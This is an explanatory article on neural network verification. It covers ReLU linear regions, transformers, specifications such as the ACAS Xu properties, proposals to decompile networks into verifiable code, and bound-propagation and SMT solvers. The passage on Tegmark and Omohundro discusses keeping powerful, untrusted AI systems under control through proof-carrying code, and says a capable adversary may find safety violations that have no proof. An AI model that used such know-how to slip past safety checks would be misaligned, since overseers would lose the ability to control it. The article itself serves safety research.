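# Decompiling and Formally Verifying Neural Networks

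## What it means to inspect, decompile and verify a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. An engineer chooses the form of the function, and a training procedure sets the weights by repeated small corrections until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Inspection is the attempt to find that rule by examining the weights and the values inside the running network, to see which parts produce a behaviour and how. Decompilation translates the weights into a readable program that computes the same function, exactly or approximately. Formal verification proves that the network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Solvers already prove properties of networks that no one has inspected, although some researchers hold that the three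 steps have to happen in the order given here.

### Layers, ReLU units and affine regions

A plain feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each value in a layer is a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, plus a constant (the bias), followed by a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z): a positive z passes through unchanged and a negative z becomes 0. In the notation of Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper that introduced a solver for such networks, layer i has a weight matrix W and a bias vector B and computes

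V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i).

Without the ReLU the whole stack would collapse into one affine formula, that is, a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

The worked example in *Reluplex* is small enough to follow by hand. The network has one input x, two hidden units and one output. In the printed equations, the hidden units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Only the first unit is active when x is positive, which makes the output x, and only the second is active when x is negative, which makes it −x. The equations therefore give the absolute value of x, with one affine formula on each side of zero. Katz and colleagues describe the output as always identical to the input, but under the printed equations this is true only when x is not negative. Their query restricts x to between 0 and 1, where the output does equal the input.

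*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) defines the activation pattern of an input as the list of which units are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, each unit either always passes its value along or always returns zero, so any ReLU network reduces to one affine formula. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polyhedron, called a linear region.

The number of regions grows quickly with the number of units. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example of a network with two inputs, three units in its first layer and one in its second. The three first-layer units draw three straight lines that cut the plane into seven regions. The boundary of the fourth unit bends wherever it crosses one of those lines, and it splits six of the seven regions in two, for a total of thirteen. A network with n units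 has at most 2^n patterns, which is about 10^90 for 300 units. Trained networks have far fewer. According to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), the count typically grows as a polynomial in the number of units, with the input dimension as its degree. For 300 units and five inputs, that still suggests roughly 300^5, or two trillion, up to a constant factor.

A ReLU network is equivalent to an explicit program, a very long list of cases with a simple formula for each. Nobody could read it, and Gaines and Bi note that for most networks nobody could even compute it.

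### The transformer

Language models use a different design, the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. This sum starts the residual stream, a running total at each position to which every later component adds its output.

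Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For position i, a head computes a score α(i, s) for each position s up to and including i, by multiplying a "query" vector from i with a "key" vector from s. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1,

a(i, s) = exp α(i, s) / Σ_{s′ ≤ i} exp α(i, s′),

and adds to the stream at i a weighted average of vectors from those positions. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") are small feedforward networks that act on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at each position into one score per vocabulary item, and the highest score marks the likeliest next token.

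One more operation causes a surprising amount of trouble for anyone who wants an exact translation. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in the stream at a steady scale. It subtracts from a vector x its mean x̄, divides by its standard deviation, and applies learned constants γ and β:

(x − x̄) / √(σ²(x) + ε) · γ + β.

The divisor depends on x, so the operation is not affine, and neither are the exponentials in the attention weights. The input space therefore no longer divides into regions where the network is affine. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is guaranteed to be exact only if a constant can replace that divisor without changing the model's behaviour.

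### Specifications, tests and proofs

A proof needs a statement to prove. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the statement, or specification, as a pair: a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. The network f satisfies the specification when

for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

The inputs that satisfy P are the bounded domain of the claim. A counterexample is an input for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails.

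The oldest benchmark in the field comes from aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS Xu is a system for unmanned aircraft that takes in measurements of a nearby intruder and advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly, left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and they explored an array of 45 small networks, under 3 megabytes in all, as a replacement. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU units and five outputs, one score per advisory, and the lowest score wins. Property 3 of the benchmark covers an intruder straight ahead and approaching:

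| Input | Precondition |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder from the aircraft's own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees either side) |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | at least 3.10 radians (π is exactly opposite) |
| Aircraft's own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

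The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks on which they checked it. The proof covers only the inputs in the table. Relative headings run from −π to π, so an intruder with a heading of −3.12 radians is also flying almost straight at the aircraft, but the precondition excludes it.

Before the networks were introduced, certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests check finitely many points in a domain that contains infinitely many. For example, suppose we claim that the small network with two hidden units outputs x for every x between 0 and 1. A million test points would all pass, but they would not prove the claim for the points between them. We can prove it for the whole interval because the first unit returns x there, the second returns 0, and the output is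 their sum. The claim is false on the wider interval from −1 to 1, where x = −0.5 is a counterexample because the output is 0.5.

When a solver finds a counterexample, either the network or the specification could be at fault. Property 2 of the same benchmark required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 of 36 networks. Closer examination showed that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory and the specification had not accounted for this.

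A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound, and a complete verifier can still be slow. Katz and colleagues prove that the rules of their method are both sound and complete, yet their program ran out of time on four of the 45 networks when checking property 1. The program also uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. They added checks on the accumulated error but state that these do not guarantee soundness. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers usually work on a translated copy of the network, often with exact real numbers, while the deployed version runs in floating point. Most proofs in this literature are therefore about a mathematical model of the network.

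### The comparison with software, and where it fails

Software engineers have long had to work out what programs do without their source code. A compiler turns source code, which has named variables and functions, into a binary file of machine instructions. An analyst who has only the binary works backwards. A disassembler lists the instructions in symbolic form, which is nearly mechanical. A decompiler then reconstructs variables, loops and functions from these instructions, producing something close enough to source code for a person to reason about what the program does. Analysts seldom recover the whole program and usually look only for the part that bears on their question.

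Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* applies this picture to neural networks. The weights correspond to the binary, and the architecture to the machine that runs it. On this view, mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, is a form of reverse engineering. The comparison fits well at the lowest level. Disassembling a network is trivial, since anyone with the weight file can write out every multiplication and addition, and all the difficulty lies in the next stage.

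The comparison also weakens here, because a trained network never had an original like the source code behind a binary, which a person wrote for a purpose, in parts small enough to think about one at a time. A decompiler does not recover the names and comments, but it reconstructs something that existed. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) discuss this problem for certification in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, engineers are expected to trace source code to low-level requirements, which are precise enough that a programmer could write the code from them without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that such requirements generally do not exist for networks, because if engineers could break the task down that far, they could program it by hand. Engineers turn to networks for tasks where this has failed, as it did for decades in computer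 vision. The training data, architecture and training settings take the place of the missing requirements.

They also class the weights as memory values, not code, because training changes only the numbers that the code reads. This contradicts Olah less than it seems to, since a virtual machine also reads its program as data. But a compiled program has instructions with fixed meanings, and a matrix of weights has nothing comparable to mark where one function stops and another starts.

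A network may contain no short program to recover. One that has memorised a table of random numbers has no description much shorter than the table. Other networks do contain a short program, even though their literal translation is enormous. Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to find the most frequent character in a string. Its direct translation into their dialect of RASP runs to 16,201,616 lines, but only three remained after they pruned the parts with no causal effect on the output. The same method failed on models that could not handle inputs longer than those in training, and Huang and colleagues suspect that these models contain no concise algorithm. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training data is so varied, though parts of one might. The ACAS Xu networks are an intermediate case, since they have no source code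 but their answers can be compared with the lookup table.

### A readable explanation, a tested match and a proof

Suppose an analyst reports that a network computes the absolute value of its input. How much we should trust this claim depends on the evidence for it.

It may be only a readable explanation, one that a person can follow, such as a sentence, a program, or a circuit (a subset of the network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour). Being readable does not make an explanation more likely to be true. For example, "The output is always identical to the input" is a clear description of the small network above, but it is wrong for every negative x.

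A tested match adds a measurement of faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation agrees with what the network computes. Huang and colleagues run the extracted program and the original model on random inputs and accept the program if the two make the same predictions on at least 90 per cent of the inputs. An input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every position where the model was trained to give an answer, which is stricter than averaging over positions. A program can still pass while disagreeing with the model on one input in ten, and the score does not guarantee agreement on inputs unlike those sampled.

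A proved equivalence replaces the sample with a bounded domain. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a circuit C and the full network G to satisfy

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where δ is a tolerance and Z consists of small continuous neighbourhoods around chosen inputs. In their experiments on image classifiers, circuits that had been selected by sampling could lose their agreement with the network under minute changes to the input. The proof has an edge too, since an image outside all the neighbourhoods is not covered.

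The distinction matters most when someone wants to prove a property of the readable program and then claim it for the network. Suppose a program g stands in for one of the aircraft networks, f, and a proof shows that each of g's five scores is within δ of f's everywhere in the precondition P. If, throughout P, g scores "clear of conflict" more than 2δ above some other advisory, then f also scores it above that advisory, because each of the two scores differs by at most δ between g and f. Property 3 then holds for the network as well. A 90 per cent match on samples would not be enough to replace the proved bound, because the disagreements could all lie inside P.

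## The claim that inspection must come first

The argument for inspecting a network before proving anything about it has a moderate form and a strong form. In the moderate form, researchers keep the network in use and understand, repair and certify it piece by piece. In the strong form, they turn what the network has learned into ordinary code, prove the code correct, and run it in place of the network.

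### Locate, intervene, certify

Neel Somani, an independent researcher, set out the moderate form in an online essay. Researchers disagree about what mechanistic interpretability should ultimately deliver, and Somani argues for debuggability, by which he means the ability to trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism predictably, and certify that the desired behaviour survives on a bounded domain. He does not think a readable explanation is enough. The Signal's promotional profile *Neel Somani* (January 2026), which repeats the essay's main points, quotes him as saying that explanations which fail once someone intervenes on the network may "sound plausible, yet provide no reliable handle for control".

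Debugging begins with localisation, which means finding the mechanism responsible for a behaviour. Suppose a language model sometimes prints a customer's account number, and an analyst blames one attention head. In the most demanding version of this stage, a solver searches the whole domain D for inputs that contradict the analyst. It might find a prompt on which the number leaks while the head is inactive, so there must be another route. Or it might find a prompt on which the head is active and nothing leaks, so the head probably has other work to do. If B(x) means that the behaviour occurs on input x, and M(x) that the mechanism is active, then a complete search that finds neither has established

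for every x in D, B(x) if and only if M(x).

The next stage is intervention, in which the engineer changes the head, the MLP layer, or some part of the activations. The change must remove the failure throughout the specified domain D without making anything else in D worse. A strict version of this requirement is that the edited network f′ gives an acceptable output for every input in D on which the original network f fails, and that f′(x) = f(x) for every other x in D.

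Certification requires proving claims about every input in a domain D. Somani gives the example of proving that a model produces no harmful token on any input in D. A certificate can also concern part of the network, for instance that a circuit cannot bypass a guard layer unless a particular feature is active. Because these claims must hold for every input, he regards solvers as indispensable to interpretability.

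That is an argument that inspection needs formal verification, nearly the reverse of this section's title. The dependence of verification on inspection comes from the order of his stages, each of which requires more understanding than the one before. He also says exhaustive reasoning is possible once researchers have reduced a model to components that suit a verifier.

### Local programs, subspaces and circuits

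Somani's sketch of decompilation starts from what he calls local programs. A local program is an explicit region of inputs together with the affine formula that the network follows there:

if Gx ≤ g, then the output is Ax + b.

The inequalities are the guard conditions. In a ReLU network, each linear region is a local program, and the small absolute-value network has two such regions, which meet at x = 0. Somani wants inputs to satisfy their guards with some margin, so that a small change does not switch the formula. At x = 0.5 the input can fall by 0.5 before the formula switches, but at x = 0.001 it can fall by only 0.001.

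His looser example, from a language model, is an attention head that helps break text into paragraphs. Its attention weight exceeds some threshold when the previous token is a line break or a discourse marker. He labels this pattern "empirically verified", so it has been tested but not yet proved as a guard.

In the second step, Somani examines the activations, which form a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers at each layer. He looks for a subspace spanned by a few directions whose meaning stays stable across contexts, such as a marker of syntax or sentiment. Moving the activations along one of these directions should change the model's behaviour predictably. An engineer could then limit that direction instead of disabling the whole head.

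The last step combines the local programs and subspaces into a circuit with a declared interface, a bounded domain and a list of permitted interventions. A solver must then prove that the circuit is equivalent to a symbolic specification, or that the specification soundly approximates it. Somani's prototype, *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), attempts this for tiny circuits that close quotation marks or track bracket depth. It trains a small ReLU network to match the circuit exactly on a finite domain, typically sequences of five to ten tokens over a small alphabet. It then searches for a short Python program, and a solver either proves that the program and the ReLU network agree on the whole domain or returns a counterexample.

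Somani does not expect a trained transformer to decompile into a single symbolic program, because transformers also compute with continuous geometry and with representations spread over many units. He also does not expect to find a unique cause for each output, because pathways overlap and compensate for one another. He asks only that the identified mechanisms be enough to explain and control the behaviour within the domain. He rules out global safety proofs because, even if someone defined "harmful" formally, the unrestricted input space of a frontier model would be beyond any verification technique he can foresee. He compares this to Chrome, where engineers can prove that specific routines are memory-safe but nobody can prove that the browser will never crash.

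### Somani's own test of the route

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) later tried to do this on a model the size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The tasks were to pick the right closing quotation mark (single or double) and the right closing bracket (square or curly). He selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested each one once on fresh prompts.

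Localisation repeatedly produced circuits that scored very well by most standards but still missed some prompts, and a single miss disproves a claim about every input. A bracket circuit that was perfect on its selection prompts got 247 of 256 new ones right. The next attempt used more selection data and got 255 of 256. In the last round, a quote circuit with 17 connections missed one prompt in 512, while the bracket circuit got all 512 right only because it kept all 144 heads.

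He also found the kind of bypass that his localisation stage is meant to expose. The quote circuit relied on two attention heads, but the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts with both disabled. When he replaced the heads' attention patterns with short programs and retrained the whole model, it eventually reached exact behaviour. However, removing both programs did not change the model's choices.

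Somani succeeded by altering the model more deliberately. He had already removed layer normalisation, which slightly reduced language-modelling performance. He then froze every parameter outside the two program heads and trained only the matrices through which those heads read and write the residual stream. A circuit with three connections and one program head then passed every check on the 1,280 prompts. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on each prompt would have been enough to establish its choices there. The proof also shows that each choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in every coordinate of the final residual stream, which covers infinitely many cases.

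Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". His guarantee applies to the altered model, and he does not claim that the original computes its answer the same way. This is one researcher's result on one narrow task, but it gives some reason to doubt his earlier picture, in which the analyst first finds a mechanism in the trained network and then certifies it.

### Running the code instead of the network

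Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the much larger proposal that powerful hardware run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. They expect, controversially by their own description, that such software will generally not consist of neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. Networks would help discover the algorithms and knowledge, and ordinary code would put them to use.

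Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance if verified code that replicates a trained network's function replaces it, because the network's advantage lies in learning rather than execution. A network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so training can use the gradient of the error to reduce it in small steps, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no gradient to follow. Once training is over, this advantage is gone, and the network is just one way to organise a large parallel computation.

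Code extracted from a network is plausibly easier to verify than the weights if the network has learned a compact algorithm, but this is less clear if the network has mostly memorised its answers.

They insist on proof much more firmly than on inspection, which is only one of their two ways of getting the code. The other is to have an AI system write the program directly, and eventually the proof too, so that nobody needs to inspect the network. They worry that a system able to turn all its own knowledge into code may already have to be as capable as the systems they want to control, so they also propose a second AI system that examines the first one's weights and converts what it finds into code. They even allow a system to remain inscrutable if it supplies a proof of safety for each action it recommends, since a simple checker can validate the proof even when the system that produced it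 is untrusted.

The same is true of their argument that this is the only path to controllable AI. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they infer that a safety property without a proof must have a violation somewhere, which a capable adversary may find. But a proof can be far too long to write down, so failing to find one is weak evidence of a flaw. A proof that listed every state would also require no understanding of the system. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects more pessimistic opinions, including that it is most likely impossible to prove any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system.

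Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, tried extraction on a small scale in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They too propose transforming AI models into programs that a verifier can handle. Their system, MIPS, converts small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) into Python, and it solved 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. They also proved, with manual work in the verification language Dafny, that an extracted program for adding binary numbers is correct for all binary numbers, not only those in the test set.

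Under the strong proposal, such a proof does not need to hold for the network, because the network is never deployed. But the specification must cover everything people wanted from the network, since the proof will still hold if extraction loses an ability that the specification omits.

### The premises and how to test them

Neither Somani nor Tegmark and Omohundro lay out their reasoning as a deduction. Put together, it comes to roughly this:

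1. The search for a proof about an opaque network grows too fast as networks get larger.
2. Many of the properties people care about refer to things inside the network.
3. A readable program exposes structure that a proof can use.

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. If every extra symbol doubles the number of candidates, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates for a proof of 40 symbols. If the task splits into two independent proofs of 20 symbols each, there are only about 2.1 million in total. The functions in human-written code are natural places to split the task, which a matrix of weights lacks.

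A solver can also split a problem without anyone understanding it first, for example into the case where a certain ReLU unit is on and the case where it is off. A solver settled most of the queries about the collision-avoidance networks despite the enormous number of possible cases, so an exponential worst case does not establish the premise. A better test would hold the property and the solver fixed and measure how running time grows with network size.

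Somani provides some evidence for this claim. At GPT-2 scale, direct translations of his neural circuits into solver formulas were intractable, because attention multiplies unknowns by other unknowns across vectors of 768 numbers. However, he had already located these circuits by inspection, and that did not make them tractable. He still had to replace the attention calculation with a fixed program.

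**Internal properties.** Property 3 of the collision-avoidance benchmark mentions only inputs and outputs. Somani's examples are different, such as a guarantee that a circuit cannot activate a forbidden feature on domain D. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) similarly call for governance mechanisms that verify "internal alignment, not just behavioral compliance". If h(x) is the vector of activations at some layer, v the direction that represents the feature and t a threshold, the guarantee could read

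for every x in D, v · h(x) ≤ t.

A solver can treat this as an ordinary query, because h(x) is just the output of a shorter network. Inspection is used to choose v. If v tracks the wrong thing, or if the same feature also appears along another direction, a correct proof will give false reassurance. Testing this premise requires checking whether people could restate the properties they want in terms of outputs and, where they cannot, whether inspection identifies v reliably enough to build a guarantee on it.

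**Exposed structure.** The extracted adder shows how much a program can help. It works from the lowest digits upwards. At position k it takes one digit from each number, s_k and t_k, and the carry b_k, which starts at 0. It outputs y_k, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. The next carry, b_{k+1}, is 1 if at least two of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible combinations, and in each of them

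s_k + t_k + b_k = y_k + 2b_{k+1}.

If we multiply this equation by 2^k and add up the equations for all n positions, the intermediate carries cancel. The sum of the two input numbers then equals the output plus 2^n times the final carry, which is correct addition. This argument requires checking eight cases and works for numbers of any length. Trying every pair of inputs would take about a million runs for ten-digit binary numbers and more than 10^38 for 64-digit ones.

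The proof depends on knowing that b is the carry. The recurrent network represents the carry only by which of four clusters its activation vector falls in, so someone has to find and decode those clusters before the proof can be written.

Binary addition is a favourable example because people knew a short algorithm for it long before anyone trained a network. There may be no comparable algorithm for recognising a face. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues) goes a step beyond arithmetic programs, using the reverse-engineered algorithm of a small transformer to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. A fair test of the premise compares how much work it takes to prove the same property of the same network with and without an explanation, including the work of finding the explanation and connecting it to the weights.

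### Three readings of "must"

Someone can prove properties of a network without first inspecting it, so the claim is false if "must" means logical necessity. Katz and colleagues did this in their collision-avoidance proofs. Their solver used the weights, as any exact proof has to, but it neither required nor produced an account of what any unit was for. Verification can even come first and help with inspection, as it does when Hadad and colleagues use network verifiers to discover circuits.

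"Must" may instead mean that inspection is necessary in practice for large networks. On this reading, solvers that treat the network as opaque will stop being useful beyond some size, and inspection will let proofs continue past that point. Both claims need evidence. Showing that unaided solvers fail would not be enough, because engineers can also train networks that are easier to verify, change the architecture as Somani did, or have an AI system write verifiable code directly.

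Inspection also has to work on large networks to be useful for verification. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, contend that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. If they are right, requiring inspection first would postpone proofs indefinitely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is less pessimistic and holds that the field can have significant impact without near-complete understanding. That view is compatible with Somani's partial, local guarantees, but it gives little support to the strong form, which needs an extracted program complete enough to replace the network.

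The remaining reading is that some properties can't be verified without inspection. Before a solver can prove that a model never activates a forbidden feature, someone has to specify which activations count as that feature, and this takes inspection regardless of the solver's speed or the network's size. How much this matters depends on how many important properties can't be restated in terms of inputs and outputs, and on how precisely inspection can identify the internal quantities they involve.

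## How solvers prove properties of a network without understanding it

To prove a property of a network that nobody has inspected, most solvers calculate limits on the values inside it. When the limits are too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into cases. A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods differ:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1.

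The two units receive z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The output y never exceeds 2, which it reaches at x1 = x2 = 1. So "y is at most 3.5" and "y is at most 2.5" are both true, but some methods can prove only the first, and the crudest can prove neither.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for every value from each layer to the next. The largest possible value of a weighted sum combines the upper limits of the inputs that have positive weights with the lower limits of those that have negative weights. For a layer with weight matrix W, bias b and inputs between l and u, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the limits as

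lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU then turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

In the example, z1 and z2 both lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound on y is sound but too loose to prove either statement. The z1 unit outputs 2 only when x2 is 1, and the z2 unit outputs 2 only when x2 is −1. Bounding each unit separately loses this conflict, so the calculation adds two maxima that can never occur together.

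The error compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced more precise bounds with interval bounds in some middle layers of digit-recognition networks to spread the work over two graphics processors (GPUs). The final bounds barely changed with two layers of 256 units, but they moved by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

### Linear bounds

A solver can avoid much of this loss by keeping a formula in the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. Affine layers pose no difficulty, since an affine formula of an affine formula is still affine. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, there are three possibilities. If l is at least 0, the output is z. If u is at most 0, the output is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, and the solver has to enclose its bent graph between straight lines. The line above it joins the two ends of the graph:

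ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the graph, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two units' lines gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2.

The two x2 terms cancel, which the interval calculation missed because it treated them as independent. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. This proves that y is at most 3.5 but does not settle whether it is at most 2.5, since an upper line can overestimate a unit's output. At x1 = x2 = 1, for instance, the z2 unit outputs 0, but its upper line gives 1.

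*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which does the same for deeper networks by working backwards. To find an upper limit, it starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. It replaces each undecided unit with its upper line if the unit's weight is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative. It then rewrites the sum in terms of the previous layer's units, and repeats the two steps until only the inputs remain. The result is a single affine formula, whose maximum over a box is easy to find one input at a time. The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN first has to bound every hidden unit, which it can do by treating that unit as the output of a shorter network. CROWN also has lines for curved functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

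The lower line of each unit can have any slope α between 0 and 1 and still give a valid limit. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses gradients to tune these slopes, a refinement now known as α-CROWN, and the search can stop at any time without losing soundness. If both units in the example have the same slope, the lower limit on y is the minimum of α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) = 2αx1, which is −2 for α = 1, −1 for α = 0.5 and 0, the true minimum, for α = 0. Tuning cannot improve the upper limit of 3, because it depends only on the upper lines, which are completely determined by l and u. In a deeper network, tuning can often improve the upper limit too, because better slopes in early layers tighten l and u in later ones.

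An alternative is to give all the lines at once to a linear programming solver, which optimises an affine formula subject to linear inequalities. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that ideally chosen slopes reach the same answer when l and u are fixed. Its method can also adjust l and u along the way, which sometimes gives a better answer, and it runs efficiently on GPUs, where linear programming solvers are hard to parallelise. But the slopes take up a lot of memory. If every hidden unit had its own set, the number of slopes would grow with the square of both depth and width, so Wang and colleagues share sets within a layer. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments with case splitting, the slopes still used more memory than the network's weights.

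### Branch and bound

In the example, no choice of lines brings the upper limit below 3 while both units are undecided. Branch and bound therefore picks an undecided unit and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. It computes limits for each case, discards the cases they settle, and splits the rest again.

Suppose it splits on z1 to prove that y is at most 2.5.

- If z1 is negative, that unit outputs 0. Then y is at most z2/2 + 1, which is never more than 2, and this case is finished.
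- If z1 is at least 0, the unit outputs x1 + x2. With the upper line for the other unit, y is at most 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, which can still be 3. The solver has to split again.
  - If z2 is also at least 0, y equals 2x1, which is at most 2.
  - If z2 is negative, y equals x1 + x2, which is at most 2.

There are four combinations of on and off, but the solver needed only three cases because it never had to split the case where z1 is negative.

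| Method | Upper limit on y | "y is at most 3.5" | "y is at most 2.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | not proved | not proved |
| Linear bounds | 3 | proved | not proved |
| Linear bounds, split on z1 only | 3 | proved | not proved |
| Linear bounds, split on both units where needed | 2 | proved | proved |

Splitting must eventually give an answer, because a ReLU network has finitely many units and becomes affine once the solver has fixed them all. However, the limits for each case have to take into account the conditions that define it. In the case where z1 is at least 0, the z2 unit contributes at least 0 to y, so y is at least x1 + x2. Plain CROWN would minimise x1 + x2 over the whole square and give a lower limit of −2, at a point where z1 is negative and the case does not apply.

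β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, corrects this by subtracting β(x1 + x2) from the formula, for some β that is not negative. Since x1 + x2 is at least 0 throughout the case, the subtraction can only lower the formula, which remains a valid lower limit. With β = 1 the limit becomes 0, which is exact. Gradients can tune β in the same way as α.

The same technique also detects cases that contain no inputs. Suppose the domain restricts x1 to between −1 and −0.5. Either unit can be on by itself, but they cannot both be on, because z1 + z2 equals 2x1, which is negative. If the solver assumes that both are on and subtracts β(z1 + z2), the lower limit rises by at least β. The limit therefore grows without bound as β increases, which proves that the case is empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect empty cases, so branch and bound built on it needs a separate linear programming check to be complete.

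Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on small image classifiers, allowing an hour for each property. On one of these networks, a method that solved a linear program for every case averaged 1,021 branches and 2,368 seconds, and ran out of time on 36 per cent of the properties. β-CROWN averaged 208,018 branches and 118 seconds, and left 3 per cent unresolved. It was faster despite examining two hundred times as many cases because each case took far less time. The choice of unit to split also matters. This version of β-CROWN tries a few promising splits and keeps the best, whereas a version that relied on a quick estimate of each split's benefit needed 509,609 branches and 226 seconds.

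A solver can also split the inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for controllers of physical systems. Cutting the example's square at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5 gives three strips, on which linear bounds limit y to at most 1.34, 1.8 and 2.4. That proves y is at most 2.5 without fixing either unit. Splitting the inputs would never prove that y is at most 2, however small the boxes became. Any box with its corner at x1 = x2 = 1 contains points on both sides of z2 = 0, so the upper line for that unit is still slightly above the true value at the corner. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, which have five, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

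### Reluplex, Marabou and NeuralSAT

Another family of solvers grew out of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the study of programs that decide whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers or other objects. Such a solver takes the precondition, the network's equations and the negation of the postcondition. It proves the property by showing that no values satisfy all three.

A direct translation splits each ReLU into two cases, which could produce 2^n separate problems for n units. Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to avoid most of this splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints that starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects values that are out of bounds. Reluplex represents each unit's input and output as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation.

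Take the false claim that y is always below 1.5. A counterexample needs y to be at least 1.5, and the search, slightly simplified, could go like this:

1. Every variable starts at 0. Since y is too small, the solver raises it to 1.5 and, to keep the final sum correct, sets the z1 unit's output to 1.5.
2. That unit's input is still 0, which contradicts the ReLU. The solver raises z1 to 1.5 by setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5.
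3. Now z2 is 0.5 but its unit still outputs 0. The solver corrects the output to 0.5, and y becomes 2.

Every constraint now holds, so x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5 is a counterexample, which the solver found without splitting. If the query instead required y to be above 2.5, no series of repairs could succeed. Reluplex splits on a unit after repairing it five times, and here every case would end in a contradiction.

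As it searches, Reluplex also tightens the limits on each variable, which can fix more units as on or off. On the collision-avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the 300 units settled the rest. When a contradiction comes from an earlier split, the solver undoes that split and every later one. Stanford Engineering's *Finally, a peek inside the 'black box' of machine learning systems* puts the search at about a million cases instead of 2^300, but that is only a rough guide. Katz and colleagues' published counts range from 23,940 splits for one property, proved on 42 networks, to 1,522,384 for another, proved on 41. They also tested solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, allowing four hours for each query. Reluplex answered all eight, a commercial linear programming solver answered three, and none of the four general SMT solvers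 answered more than two.

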